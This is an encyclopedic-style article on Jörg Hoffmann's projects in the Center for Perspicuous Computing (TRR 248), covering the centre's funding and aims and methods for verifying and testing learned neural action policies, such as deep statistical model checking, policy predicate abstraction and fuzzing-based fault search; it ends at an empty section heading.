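# Jörg Hoffmann's role in the Center for Perspicuous Computing (TRR 248)

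## The centre, its aims and Hoffmann's projects

The Center for Perspicuous Computing (CPEC) is a German research centre that studies how to build software and AI systems whose behaviour people can understand, check and correct. Its formal name is Transregional Collaborative Research Centre 248, "Foundations of Perspicuous Software Systems", and its two main sites are Saarland University in Saarbrücken and the Technische Universität (TU) Dresden. The centre opened in January 2019, and Jörg Hoffmann, a professor of computer science at Saarland University, has since co-led five of its projects. Most of this work concerns programs that have learned which action to take in which situation, and the people who must decide whether to rely on them.

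The Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), the German Research Foundation, funds the centre. On its *Collaborative Research Centres* page, the DFG defines such centres as long-term university institutions that run for up to twelve years, in four-year periods, and consist of many projects, each with one or more leaders. Normally one university applies, but in the "Transregio" variant two or three apply together and share their resources. The members have to apply again before each new period, so projects and leaders can change every four years. Hoffmann's list of projects changed at the start of 2023.

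### Partners, size and money

Saarland University is the applicant and TU Dresden the co-applicant. The DFG's *TRR 248* record also lists the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and TU Wien as participants. During the second funding period, CPEC reported having about 80 researchers, 50 of them doctoral students. Holger Hermanns, who holds Saarland University's chair of dependable systems and software, headed the centre as its speaker until December 2024. According to TU Dresden's report on the members' vote, Raimund Dachselt, professor of multimedia technology in Dresden, took over in January 2025, with Hermanns as deputy.

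The DFG granted eleven million euros for 15 projects in the first four years, according to Saarland Informatics Campus' *New Collaborative Research Center*; about six million of that went to the Saarland. For the second period, from 2023 to 2026, it granted around 13 million euros for 14 projects. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Collaborative Research Center on Perspicuous Computing receives another double-digit million amount* reports a split of eight million for the Saarland and five million for Dresden. The second-period total is roughly 3.25 million euros a year, about average for a collaborative research centre, since the DFG spent 882 million euros on 263 of them in 2025.

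On 26 November 2026, TU Dresden announced in *Für verständliche und kontrollierbare Softwaresysteme* (2026) that the DFG had approved a third funding period, from 2027 to 2030, again with about 13 million euros. This period is the last because it brings the centre to the twelve-year limit. By the time of the announcement, the network had grown to about a hundred researchers and included the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and partners in Freiburg and Braunschweig. A panel of 16 reviewers had visited Dresden in late August. The plan they examined has a new central aim, "actionable perspicuity", which TU Dresden's *Newsletter # 112* (2026) describes as understanding that people and other systems can act on directly and use to intervene. The members connect this aim with the European Union's AI Act, whose rules for high-risk systems include human oversight.

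### What the centre means by perspicuity

"Perspicuous" is a formal word for lucid, and can describe a clear text or a person who explains things clearly. The centre applies the second sense to machines, calling a system perspicuous if it can explain its behaviour in a form that people can understand. In the centre's view, most current systems cannot do this because engineers build them to compute results and pass them on, without producing an account of how those results came about.

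The announcement of the centre's founding used the example of a self-driving Uber car that hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's sensors had registered the woman, but its on-board computer had classified their signal as false, and experts needed weeks to find that out.

The centre distinguishes two kinds of account of a system's behaviour. An *explication* is formal and often mathematical, while an *explanation* is one that a human user can understand. The centre derives explanations from explications. For a crash like the one in Tempe, the explication might be a trace through the software showing which rule discarded which detection, and when. The explanation would be a few sentences or a picture based on that trace, and an engineer and a judge would need different explanations.

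This is partly a division of labour. Specialists in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving properties of programs, supply the explications, and specialists in human-computer interaction, visualisation and language processing turn them into explanations. But it also sets a standard for good explanations, because one derived from a correct formal account can be checked against that account, unlike a plausible story told after the event.

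The centre distinguishes three stages in a system's life at which people need such accounts. At *design time*, engineers are still building the system and can change it easily. At *run time*, the system is operating, and a user or overseer has to follow what it does. *Inspection time* comes after a malfunction, or when someone wants to improve the system. For run time, Hermanns drew a comparison with a navigation device that tells the driver why to turn as well as where.

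CPEC divides its research into three project groups, whose letters appear in the project names. According to CPEC's *Research* page, group A (Analyse & Explicate) develops algorithms that identify causes and effects in a system's behaviour. Group C (Construct) looks for ways to build systems so that their designers keep a high-level understanding of what determines that behaviour. Group E (Explain & Interact) brings in visualisation, psychology and law. All of Hoffmann's projects belong to C or E.

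### Planning and action policies

Hoffmann's field is AI planning, which uses a model of the environment to compute which actions lead from a starting state to a goal. For example, a courier might have ten parcels to move among ten addresses. A *state* records where the van and each parcel are. The model lists the available actions (drive, load and unload), when each is possible, and what it changes. A parcel can be unloaded only if it is in the van, and afterwards it is at the van's current address. A planner is a program that searches through sequences of these actions until it finds one, called a plan, that gets every parcel to its destination.

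Even this toy problem has about 260 billion states, because the van can be in ten places and each of the ten parcels can be in eleven (the ten addresses or the van). Good planners cope by visiting only a tiny part of that space. But a plan covers only the course of events the planner expected. If a road closes, the courier has to plan again, and a car or a drone may not have time for another search.

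An *action policy* removes the wait. It is a function π that maps each state *s* to the next action π(*s*). The system looks up the action for its current state, executes it, observes the resulting state and looks up the next action, so an unexpected event just leads to a different lookup. Nobody can fill in a table with 260 billion rows, so developers train a neural network to compute the function. The network takes a numerical description of the state and returns a score for each action, and the system executes the action with the highest score. Training may take a long time, but it happens at design time, and choosing an action at run time takes only one pass through the network.

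A neural network can choose actions faster than a planner, but its decisions are harder to understand and to verify, and the centre is concerned with both. A person can read the conditions and effects of actions in a planner's model but not in a network's weights. A network that behaves well in the states that came up during training may also behave badly in some of the billions of others.

### Hoffmann's route into the centre

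Hoffmann completed a doctorate at the University of Freiburg in 2002 and became known for FF, a planner that won the fully automated track of the International Planning Competition in 2000. Much of Hoffmann's later research concerned heuristic functions, which estimate how far a state is from the goal and so determine where a planner searches first. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence cited this work when it made Hoffmann a fellow, according to CPEC's *News* page.

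In earlier work with colleagues in Freiburg, Hoffmann adapted planning heuristics to UPPAAL, a widely used tool for verifying models of systems with timing constraints, so that it could find paths to undesired states more effectively. This search closely resembles planning, which looks for a path to a goal.

Hoffmann has headed the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Group at Saarland University since 2012. On the group's site, he lists one of his current primary interests as "methods to gain trust in learned action-decision components" (action policies). The group works on explaining, verifying, testing and visualising what these policies do.

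### The five projects

The centre's own site lists Hoffmann as a leader of three projects, C6, E4 and E6. The DFG's *Professor Dr. Jörg Hoffmann* entry also lists C3 and E2 as current, but the DFG's pages on those two projects, *Supervision of Dynamic Dependable Systems* and *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control*, show that his time as a project head ended in December 2022, with the first funding period. The DFG's general lists evidently keep former leaders. Matthias Hein, a machine-learning researcher who left C6 on the same date, is also still listed in the main record as one of its heads.

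Several project titles refer to cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical things such as cars, drones or factory equipment.

| Project | Aim | Co-leaders | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| C6, Fast, Safe, and Perspicuous Run-Time Planning | Make learned action policies safer and easier to understand | Maria Christakis (TU Wien); Isabel Valera (Saarland University) since January 2023; Matthias Hein (Tübingen) until December 2022 | Project and Hoffmann since 2019 |
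| E4, Immersive Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems | Let people inspect groups of autonomous agents, and large sets of states, by visual means | Raimund Dachselt, Stefan Gumhold (both TU Dresden) | Project since 2019; Hoffmann since January 2023 |
| E6, Cooperative User Interfaces as Rational Agents | Build interfaces that work out what to tell a human overseer, and how | Vera Demberg, Anna Maria Feit (both Saarland University) | Project since 2023 |
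| C3, Supervision of Dynamic Dependable Systems | Put new software variants into service quickly without adding safety risks | Christof Fetzer (TU Dresden), Holger Hermanns (Saarland University) | Project since 2019; Hoffmann until December 2022 |
| E2, Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control | Transfer control safely between machines and people | Stefan Borgwardt (TU Dresden), Vera Demberg, Antonio Krüger (both Saarland University) | Project since 2019; Hoffmann until December 2022 |

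Hoffmann exchanged two projects for two others in 2023, but there was some continuity between the old and new work. C6 had worked closely with E4 on visualisation before Hoffmann joined E4's leadership. The DFG's *Immersive Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* gives retraining neural policies after a person has visually inspected their behaviour as one of E4's current aims. Two researchers, Timo P. Gros and Johannes Schmalz, are listed under both C6 and CPEC's *E4*.

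E6 is also close to E2 in subject, as both projects deal with people who oversee drones from a control centre. Demberg, a computational linguist, co-leads both. E2 is about the critical moment when control is handed over, and E6 starts earlier, when an operator is watching and might miss something. According to CPEC's *E6* page, the project treats the interface and the user as two rational agents with a shared communication goal, and uses AI planning and a linguistic theory of cooperative conversation to choose the message and its form.

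The published pages do not show whether Hoffmann leads any project after December 2026. TU Dresden's announcement of the third period names Dachselt as speaker but does not list the projects or their leaders, and the newsletter's account of the August review has no project list either.

### What C6 set out to do

C6 is the only one of the five projects that Hoffmann has co-led throughout the centre's existence, and it is the closest to his stated interest. Its programme has two versions.

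An earlier version of CPEC's *C6* page centred on a model-based "sandbox" around a trained policy, which relied mainly on lookahead search at run time. Before carrying out the action the network selects, the system searches the model for what could follow, so that it can choose a different action if the search finds danger. For example, before each trip by a courier's electric van, the system would check whether the van could still reach a charging point afterwards.

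The leaders also planned to debug policies by analysing and running them, and to justify individual decisions by showing what other choices would have led to. Most of the techniques they named came from planning and program verification. One was nogood learning, in which a search records why it reached a dead end and then avoids every state to which that reason applies. Another was predicate abstraction, which groups states by the true-or-false conditions they satisfy, so a few groups represent very many states.

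The sandbox is gone from the current CPEC's *C6* page, whose text also appears in the DFG's *Fast, Safe, and Perspicuous Run-Time Planning*. It has six promises:

- safeguarding, which means trying to keep the system out of unsafe situations while it runs;
- verification of the policy's behaviour, ideally a proof that no permitted start leads to an unsafe state;
- testing, the search for individual states in which the policy does worse than it could;
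- explication of the policy's decisions;
- visualisation of its behaviour;
- retraining the policy with the information that all the other techniques yield.

The main addition in the current programme is retraining. The earlier programme could catch a bad action at run time and help an engineer find a fault, but it left open what would then happen to the policy. The current one uses the faults to train a better policy, so the results of inspection feed back into design. The centre as a whole moved in the same direction. The DFG's record of TRR 248 lists such feedback loops first among the three areas in which the research is expanding.

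The current text also replaces the earlier text's model-based approach with "declarative models, or simulators", a smaller change that matters for the methods. A declarative model states the conditions and effects of every action, so a program can reason about whole sets of states at once, as a proof requires. A simulator only computes the next state from one given state. It supports testing and statistical estimates, and it exists for many environments that nobody has described in logical form. Admitting simulators therefore lets C6 treat a wider range of systems, but with weaker guarantees for some of them.

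### Hoffmann's part in C3 and E2

For E2 two papers show what Hoffmann's field contributed. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, with Hoffmann among the co-authors, proposed to use automated planning and description logic, a formal language for facts and rules about a domain, to predict more reliably and earlier when a machine will have to hand control to a person. A year later much the same team evaluated handovers with advance notice and explanations in highly automated driving, in Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*

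The evidence of Hoffmann's involvement in C3 is weaker. CPEC's *C3* page lists Timo P. Gros, Thorsten Klößner and Marcel Steinmetz among its past contributors. All three have published with Hoffmann, but the page does not show what each contributor did.

### Which results belong to the centre

The FAI Group lists several funders besides the centre, and some have paid for work on neighbouring subjects, so a paper's subject alone does not show which project it came from. The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded Explaining the Space of Plans (XPP), a project with Daniele Magazzeni at King's College London, from July 2018 to June 2023. The European Union's Horizon Europe programme funded Trustworthy Planning and Scheduling with Learning and Explanations (TUPLES) from October 2022 to September 2025. The DFG also supports the group through other grants, including one for a research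 training group on "neuroexplicit" models that began in 2023. A 2021 paper on explaining plans, for example, could have come out of XPP, the centre or both.

A paper can be counted as the centre's if its acknowledgements name DFG grant 389792660 or if the centre lists it among its publications. Other work is related research, however well it fits C6's programme. All the centre's projects share the grant number, so an acknowledgement shows that the centre helped fund a paper, but not whether the money came from C6, E4 or E6. If a paper names several grants, the centre shares the credit with the other sponsors.

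## Proving or estimating that a neural policy is safe

Hoffmann and his colleagues have developed two ways to check whether a learned policy is safe. Deep statistical model checking simulates the policy many times from one start state and estimates how often it fails. Policy predicate abstraction tries to prove that the policy cannot reach an unsafe state from any of a large set of start states. The FAI Group lists both among its methods for building trust in learned policies. C6's leaders would prefer a proof, but an estimate is much easier to get.

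### Estimating the risk by simulation

*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (2020), by Gros, Hermanns, Hoffmann, Michaela Klauck and Marcel Steinmetz, introduced the simulation method. It models the environment as a Markov decision process, in which an action can have several outcomes, each with a known probability. The process leaves open which action to take. Once the network makes that choice in every state, only the outcomes are random, so a computer can simulate many runs and count the failures. The simulator doesn't need access to the network's weights, because it only passes in a state and reads off an action. If the network picks an action that is impossible in that state, the run moves to a "stalled" state, so these faults can be counted too.

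Suppose the policy's true failure probability from the start state is *q*, and *n* independent runs give the estimate *q′*. Okamoto's inequality, which the team's simulation tool offers as one of its statistical methods, limits the chance of a bad estimate:

P(|*q′* − *q*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*ε²)

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ and solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most ε = 0.01 with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), 18,445 runs are enough. The formula does not include the number of states, so the same number of runs is enough for a thousand states or a trillion. But an error of 0.01 is too large to distinguish a policy that fails once in a thousand runs from one that never fails, and reducing ε to 0.0001 raises the number of runs to about 184 million.

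In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) found that many tools use statistical methods that produce wrong results more often than their stated error rates allow. Okamoto's inequality avoids this problem because it holds for every *n* and every *q*.

### The Racetrack experiments

The team tried the method on Racetrack, a pen-and-paper game that AI researchers have long used as a benchmark. A car drives across a grid from a start line to a goal line. At each step the driver can raise or lower the horizontal and vertical speeds by one unit or keep either unchanged, which makes nine actions. To imitate a slippery road, each change of speed has a 20% chance of failing, in which case the car keeps its old velocity.

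Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, give the full results. Their networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and took in 15 numbers, including the car's position, its velocity and its distance from the walls. During reinforcement learning, a network received 100 points for reaching the goal and lost between 20 and 50 for a crash. For every cell of three maps, the team then estimated the probability that a car starting there at rest would crash, and coloured the cells by that probability. They used the same ε and confidence as in the calculation above. The confidence applies to each cell separately, so on a map with hundreds of cells a few of the estimates may be off by more than 0.01.

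On the smallest map, the best network crashed with a probability below 0.1 from most cells, but on the two larger maps the probability exceeded 0.5 over substantial areas. The team also raised the slip probability to 50% and compared the network with the best possible policy, which a conventional model checker can compute for models of this size. The network matched the best policy near the goal line but did much worse elsewhere, so the slippery road alone did not explain its failures.

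The maps also revealed faults that average return, the usual measure of training progress, did not show. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, one network's average return rose slightly, but its chance of reaching the goal from an area near the start of the map fell below 0.25. On a ring-shaped map, a network that always trained from the start line found the lower route first and never learned the upper one. Engineers can use such maps to decide where to start additional training runs, which fits C6's plan to retrain policies using what the other techniques find.

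The computation needed depended more on the policy than on the size of the map. When the team refined the grid until the model had almost 150 million states, the number of runs needed per cell hardly rose, though each run took longer. Half-trained policies took the most computation to analyse. A tool that adapts the number of runs to the variance can stop early if a policy nearly always crashes or nearly always arrives, as poor and good policies do. Covering whole maps still took a lot of processing time, 158,377 hours in the scaling study.

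The 2022 article acknowledges the DFG grant for TRR 248 alongside a European Research Council grant, the European Regional Development Fund and a research programme of Guangdong Province.

### Proving safety for many start states

A simulation from one cell doesn't prove anything about the next cell. To get such proof, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) adapted predicate abstraction, which program verifiers had used since the 1990s, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. Hoffmann supervised Marcel Vinzent's dissertation on the subject, which Vinzent (2022) outlined under the same title.

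In a small example of the method, a counter *x* runs from 0 to 10. It may start at any value up to 4, and values of 9 and above are unsafe. The policy moves the counter up if *x* is at most 5 or exactly 8, and down otherwise. A real run therefore climbs to 6 and then alternates between 5 and 6 forever, so the policy is safe. With eleven states this can be checked by hand, but the method has to establish it without following individual states.

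It begins with a set of true-or-false conditions, the predicates, which sort the states into groups called *abstract states*. With the single predicate *x* ≥ 9 there are two groups, 0–8 and 9–10. The next task is to find out which groups the policy can move between. For the step from the lower group to the upper one, the query is whether some *x* satisfies all of these conditions:

0 ≤ *x* ≤ 8, π(*x*) = up, *x* + 1 ≥ 9.

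An SMT solver, which looks for values that satisfy logical and arithmetic constraints, finds *x* = 8. The method therefore records a possible step from the lower group to the upper one. A search from the start states, which are all in the lower group, now reaches an unsafe group. This is a false alarm, because no real run reaches 8.

Adding the predicate *x* ≥ 8 splits the lower group into 0–7 and 8. The counter could leave 0–7 only by increasing from 7, but the policy decreases it there. The solver therefore finds no solution, so the search never leaves 0–7 and the policy is safe from all five start values.

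The proof is valid because every real step has a counterpart between groups, so if a real run could reach an unsafe state, the search would find a matching path. The search may also find a path that matches no real run, because a path between groups can join steps from different runs. Including the policy in the query matters because the counter by itself is unsafe, as five moves up lead from 4 to 9. Ordinary predicate abstraction considers every available action, so it could never prove safety here.

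### Putting the network into the query

In the example, π is a short rule, but for a neural policy the query has to contain the whole network. These networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron therefore adds two possible cases to the query, and two layers of 64 neurons allow up to 2¹²⁸ combinations. A general-purpose solver could build the abstraction in only a few of the team's tests.

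The team first solved an easier query, in which Marabou, a solver built for neural networks, treats the state variables as real numbers instead of integers. If Marabou finds no solution, the exact query has none either. If it finds a fractional one such as *x* = 7.4, the program tries *x* ≤ 7 and *x* ≥ 8 separately, and continues until it finds an integer solution or has ruled one out. With this method, exact answers took only slightly more computation than approximate ones.

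The team trained networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. The tasks were Racetrack, a simple transport problem, the sliding-tile 8-puzzle and Blocksworld, in which an agent restacks blocks. In Blocksworld, a state was unsafe if too many blocks stood on the table. Each test was limited to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. The method proved the Blocksworld policies safe from all start states once the predicates captured everything except the costs of moves. In the 8-puzzle, it proved safety for 4,839 of 4,900 groups of start states.

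Two simpler methods served as comparisons. Listing every state the policy can reach took less than a second per policy on Racetrack, where predicate abstraction proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every value, but ran out of memory on all the other tasks. Bounded model checking, which looks for unsafe runs of one step, then two, and so on, found short failures where they existed but never got beyond 12 steps. Its query contains a copy of the network for every step, while a predicate abstraction query needs only one copy, however long the runs are.

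Counterintuitively, with enough predicates, verifying the system together with its network was often faster than verifying the system alone, because a fixed policy visits far fewer states. The 2022 paper lists TRR 248 as its only funder, so the method is clearly the centre's own.

### Learning from false alarms

People had to supply the predicates for the 2022 version. With too few predicates, each query covers a large region and is hard to solve, and with too many, the number of groups grows rapidly. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated the choice with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which uses each false alarm to find predicates that rule it out.

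In the example with the counter, the algorithm starts without predicates, so all eleven states form one group that contains both start states and unsafe ones. The first refinement adds the unsafety condition, *x* ≥ 9, as a predicate. The next alarm is a single step up from the group 0–8 to the unsafe group. This alarm is false because no permitted start value reaches 9 in one step. The algorithm then works backwards and finds that *x* ≥ 8 must hold before a move up if *x* ≥ 9 is to hold after it. It adds *x* ≥ 8 as a predicate, and the proof succeeds.

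With a policy, an alarm can also be false because the network would pick a different action at some state on the path, even if the model permits every step. The abstraction includes that step only because the network does pick the required action in another state of the same group, the *witness*. *Witness splitting* adds predicates that separate the two states. If the path runs through *x* = 3 and the witness is *x* = 8, the new predicate is *x* < 8. A cruder alternative separates the state on the path from all others, here with *x* ≤ 2 and *x* ≥ 4. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann proved that either version ends after finitely many rounds, with a proof of safety or a real unsafe run.

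In practice, witness splitting often reached the 12-hour limit before finishing. It proved 14 of 27 policies safe, found real failures in six and left seven undecided. The table gives its results for the policies trained without regard to move costs, and for Transport.

| Task | 2 × 16 neurons | 2 × 32 neurons | 2 × 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | safe, 9 seconds | safe, 13 seconds | safe, 82 seconds |
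| 6 blocks | safe, 4 minutes | safe, 5 minutes | safe, 99 minutes |
| 8 blocks | safe, 8.1 hours | undecided | undecided |
| 8-puzzle | unsafe, 5 minutes | safe, 11.1 hours | safe, 11.7 hours |
| Transport | unsafe, 1 second | unsafe, 64 seconds | unsafe, 1 second |

The team also encoded the same policies for nuXmv, an established model checker with several algorithms. None of these algorithms proved any policy safe, but they were sometimes better than witness splitting at finding failures. On the unsafe 8-puzzle policy, one took 17 seconds, while witness splitting took 281. Witness splitting was faster on the smallest Transport network, taking 1.3 seconds against 246 for nuXmv's fastest algorithm.

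Much of the speed came from heuristic search, Hoffmann's old speciality. The program first explores the groups whose predicates differ least from the unsafety condition. For one policy with eight blocks, this cut the time from eight hours to under three minutes.

The 2023 paper acknowledges both TRR 248 and the EU project TUPLES. In the same year, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) turned to predicates that suit the particular network, because the simple thresholds of witness splitting only roughly follow the boundary between a network's choices. Their workshop paper, *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, has two co-authors from Stanford.

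### Impossible actions and chance events

The early versions also simplified how policies act. A network may give its highest score to an impossible action, such as unloading an empty van. In the 2022 model, the run then stops, and a policy that gets stuck in a safe state counts as safe. Developers usually avoid this by *applicability filtering*, where the system takes the possible action with the highest score.

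Filtering complicates the solver query, which otherwise only requires the chosen action's score to exceed every other score. Each other action must now either have a lower score or be impossible in that state, which adds another layer of either-or conditions. In 2022 the team left the problem to future work because of the computation it required. Vinzent and Hoffmann returned to it in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification: Applicability Filtering* (2024), which appears in Vinzent's publication list at Saarland University.

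The proofs described so far also simplify chance by treating every random outcome as something that may always happen, however improbable it is. This worst-case analysis can make the result uninformative. On a slippery Racetrack map, any change of speed might fail, so every policy can crash and none counts as safe. The 2022 experiments therefore used a dry road. For many real systems, it is more useful to ask whether the risk stays below an acceptable level.

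*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to prove bounds on the probability of failure. Grouping states can give such bounds because the analysis assumes the worst case for each group. If one state in a group leads to failure once in a hundred runs and another once in twenty, an analysis that cannot tell them apart has to assume one in twenty for both. That is enough if the limit is one in ten, but for a limit of one in fifty the analysis has to split the group. Unlike a simulation result, a proved bound covers a whole set of start states and has no margin of statistical error.

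Neither Vinzent's publication list nor the university library's record of the 2026 paper names any funders for these two extensions. Hermanns's work on the second extension fits the centre's programme, but under the grant-number rule that is not enough to count the extension as a result of the centre.

### What verification still requires

In *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues compared 18 papers, including the original versions of deep statistical model checking and policy predicate abstraction. They objected that both methods need a formal, executable model of the problem. They also objected that policy predicate abstraction needs access to the network's weights and predicates supplied by people, and that most of its optimisations work only for ReLU networks.

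Automatic refinement has since removed the objection about predicates, as the reviewers noted from an early workshop version. The ReLU restriction has loosened because the abstraction works for any policy that some solver can handle, and Chaahat Jain, Hoffmann and others applied it to ensembles of decision trees in a 2024 paper. The method still needs a model and the weights. A proof also applies only to the model, so it does not cover van breakdowns that the model omits.

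Network size is the more pressing limit. The largest networks in the 2023 experiments had 128 hidden neurons, and the method already failed on networks half that size with eight blocks.

### Policies that are easier to verify

One response is to change the policy instead of the verifier. *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt et al., 2026), whose co-authors include Hoffmann and his C6 co-leader Isabel Valera, replaces ordinary neurons with logical ones. A *formula neural network* first turns the state into true-or-false inputs, such as *x* = 3 or *y* ≤ 5. Each hidden neuron then joins some of these inputs with "and" or with "or", so it represents a formula that a person can read. Each action's score is a weighted sum of the true formulas, and the policy takes the possible action with the highest score.

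The team trained these networks to imitate ordinary neural policies on 26 tasks, including an abstract version of a logistics problem at Airbus. Most of the tasks had more than 100 million states. One set of networks learned to copy the action the original policy chose, and another learned to copy its scores for all actions.

Within 24 hours, the verifier produced a result for five of the 26 teachers, 12 of the students that had copied choices, and 16 of those that had copied scores. The two most striking drops in verification time were from 1,523 seconds to 35 and from 22,528 seconds to 43. Taking the true-or-false inputs from conditions already in the task's model helped, shortening the average formula from 47 conditions to 6 among the students that copied choices.

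But most of the additional verdicts were "unsafe". The verifier proved the safety of four teachers, four students that had copied scores, and only one student that had copied choices. For 18 of the 21 undecided teachers, plain simulation had already found an unsafe run, so they could not have been proved safe. The comparison also favours the students, since the team trained each in twelve configurations and counted only the best verdict.

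Making a policy verifiable could also reduce its performance. Students that copied choices reached the goal about as often as their teachers, but those that copied scores did much worse on some tasks. On the transport problem, however, the verifier proved a student safe although its teacher was not. The study acknowledges TRR 248 and the DFG's research training group on neuroexplicit models.

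## Finding a policy's faults by testing

Testing cannot prove a policy safe, but it can find mistakes in policies that a verifier cannot check in the time available. It can also find behaviour that is merely wasteful, such as a courier's van taking a detour. Hoffmann has worked on testing with Maria Christakis, his co-leader in C6, and with Marcel Steinmetz, Jan Eisenhut and Chaahat Jain, among others.

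### What counts as a fault

A crash does not show that the driver made a mistake, because some crashes are unavoidable. Earlier research on testing policies mostly looked for events that make a policy fail, without asking whether a better policy would have coped. In 2022, Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, in *Debugging a Policy*, made that question part of the definition. A *fault* (they call it a "bug") is a state from which the policy does worse than some other course of action would. If V^π(*s*) is the result that policy π achieves from state *s*, and V\*(*s*) is the best achievable result, then *s* is a fault when

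|V^π(*s*) − V\*(*s*)| > 0.

The result can be the cost of reaching the goal, or whether the policy reaches the goal or avoids a certain failure. It can differ from what the policy learned to optimise. For example, testers may look only at the safety of a driving policy that learned to balance speed against safety.

Under this definition a state can be a fault even if the policy's next action is correct, because the mistake may come many steps later. Checking each action separately would miss some failures. Suppose a van at either of two addresses can drive to its goal or to the other address. If all that matters is reaching the goal, driving to the other address is acceptable, since the van can still reach the goal from there. But a policy that always does so will shuttle between the two addresses forever.

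### Generating test states

The 2022 method uses *fuzzing*, a technique from software testing, to generate varied test states, then uses a test oracle to judge the policy's behaviour from each one.

The fuzzer starts with a pool containing only the task's initial state. It repeatedly picks a state from the pool, takes up to five random actions from there and adds the state it reaches. An optional bias favours actions after which the policy needs a long plan, and if the policy fails to reach the goal from a state on the way, the fuzzer stops there and keeps that state. An optional filter accepts only states with a value, or pair of values, that no state in the pool has yet.

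The team tested ASNets, neural policies that learn from small planning tasks and then tackle larger ones of the same kind. They used ten types of task and considered only tasks that the policy could solve from the initial state. The bias often made a large difference. In Blocksworld, the policy missed a reachable goal from 8.5% of test states on average without the bias, and from 64.4% with it. The filter hardly changed the share of faults but usually made the faults more diverse.

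The results also showed that a policy can succeed from a task's initial state and still fail from other states. On Scanalyzer, a benchmark from the International Planning Competition, the policy solved all 50 tasks from their initial states. With the bias and the filter on, it failed to reach the goal from an average of 28.5% of the test states, although the goal was reachable from all of them. That percentage is not a failure rate for normal operation, because the fuzzer is designed to search for states where the policy does badly.

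### Why judging a state is hard

To decide whether a state is a fault, an oracle has to compare the policy's result with the best possible one. Computing the best possible result means solving the planning problem optimally, and if this were practical, there would be little reason to train a policy. The team therefore used oracles that confirm some faults and leave other states undecided.

Planning researchers have many ways to calculate a lower bound on the cost of reaching a goal, but Steinmetz and colleagues showed that such bounds cannot confirm a fault. If the policy's plan costs 9 and the lower bound is 4, the best plan may still cost 9. Finding a plan that costs 7 would confirm a fault, because it would show that the policy's plan costs at least 2 more than the best one.

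One of their oracles uses Aras, an existing program that tries to shorten a given plan. Another, the lookahead oracle, tries all sequences of up to two actions and lets the policy continue from where each one ends. If one of these runs is cheaper than the policy's own, the original state is a fault. Among the Blocksworld states that the policy solved, the lookahead oracle confirmed a cheaper plan for 49% and Aras for 20%. On a transport task Aras did better, with 49% against 37%. Optimal planning was infeasible on most of the tasks, so it is unknown how many faults both oracles missed.

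A fault confirmed in this way is certain, at least in the model, because the oracle has found something better. An undecided state may still be a fault, and a long search that finds none does not rule out faults in untested states. Testing also took hours, largely because each call to an ASNet took at least 0.2 seconds. The 2022 paper acknowledges only TRR 248, so the basic method is the centre's own.

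### Comparing two related states

*Metamorphic* oracles avoid much of the planning by comparing the policy's behaviour in two related states. Suppose the policy reaches the goal at cost 6 from a state with 3 units of fuel, and at cost 9 from an otherwise identical state with 5 units. Every plan that works with 3 units also works with 5, so the second run's cost is at least 3 higher than necessary. The oracle can therefore identify the state with 5 units as a fault without searching for a plan. The first run may also be wasteful, but this comparison cannot show that.

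Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, applied the idea to three simple video games, where people had to specify which changes make a state easier. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, derived such relations automatically from the planning model. They used a *dominance function* D(*s*, *t*), which gives a guaranteed minimum for how much cheaper the goal is from *t* than from *s*. If *c* is the policy's cost and *h*\* the lowest possible cost, then

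*h*\*(*t*) ≤ *h*\*(*s*) − D(*s*, *t*) ≤ *c*(*s*) − D(*s*, *t*).

So *t* is a fault whenever *c*(*t*) is greater than *c*(*s*) − D(*s*, *t*). In the fuel example, *c*(*t*) is 9, *c*(*s*) is 6 and D is 0, so *t* is a fault. D can also be negative. If *t* has an extra obstacle that the van can always avoid at a cost of 2, then D is −2 and the best plan from *t* costs at most 8, so *t* is still a fault if *c*(*t*) is 9. To compute D, the program splits the state variables into small groups, analyses each group once and adds up the results.

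The simpler version of the oracle changes one variable of a test state and runs the policy again. Because running an ASNet is slow, a second version reuses earlier runs. It stores the lowest known cost for each tested state, and when it finds a lower-cost plan for one state, it updates the related states as well. These updates can reveal that a state tested earlier was a fault. These oracles found faults much faster than oracles based on search, and a combination of the two kinds was almost always the best.

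Later papers extended both halves of the method. In *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing* (2024), Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues looked for better ways to steer the random walks. In *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (2026), Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann compared a policy with versions saved during its own training. Their oracle can switch between these versions along the way, so even a version that never reaches the goal may supply part of a better plan. The oracle was competitive on its own and improved the other oracles when combined with them.

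### Locating the decision that made failure possible

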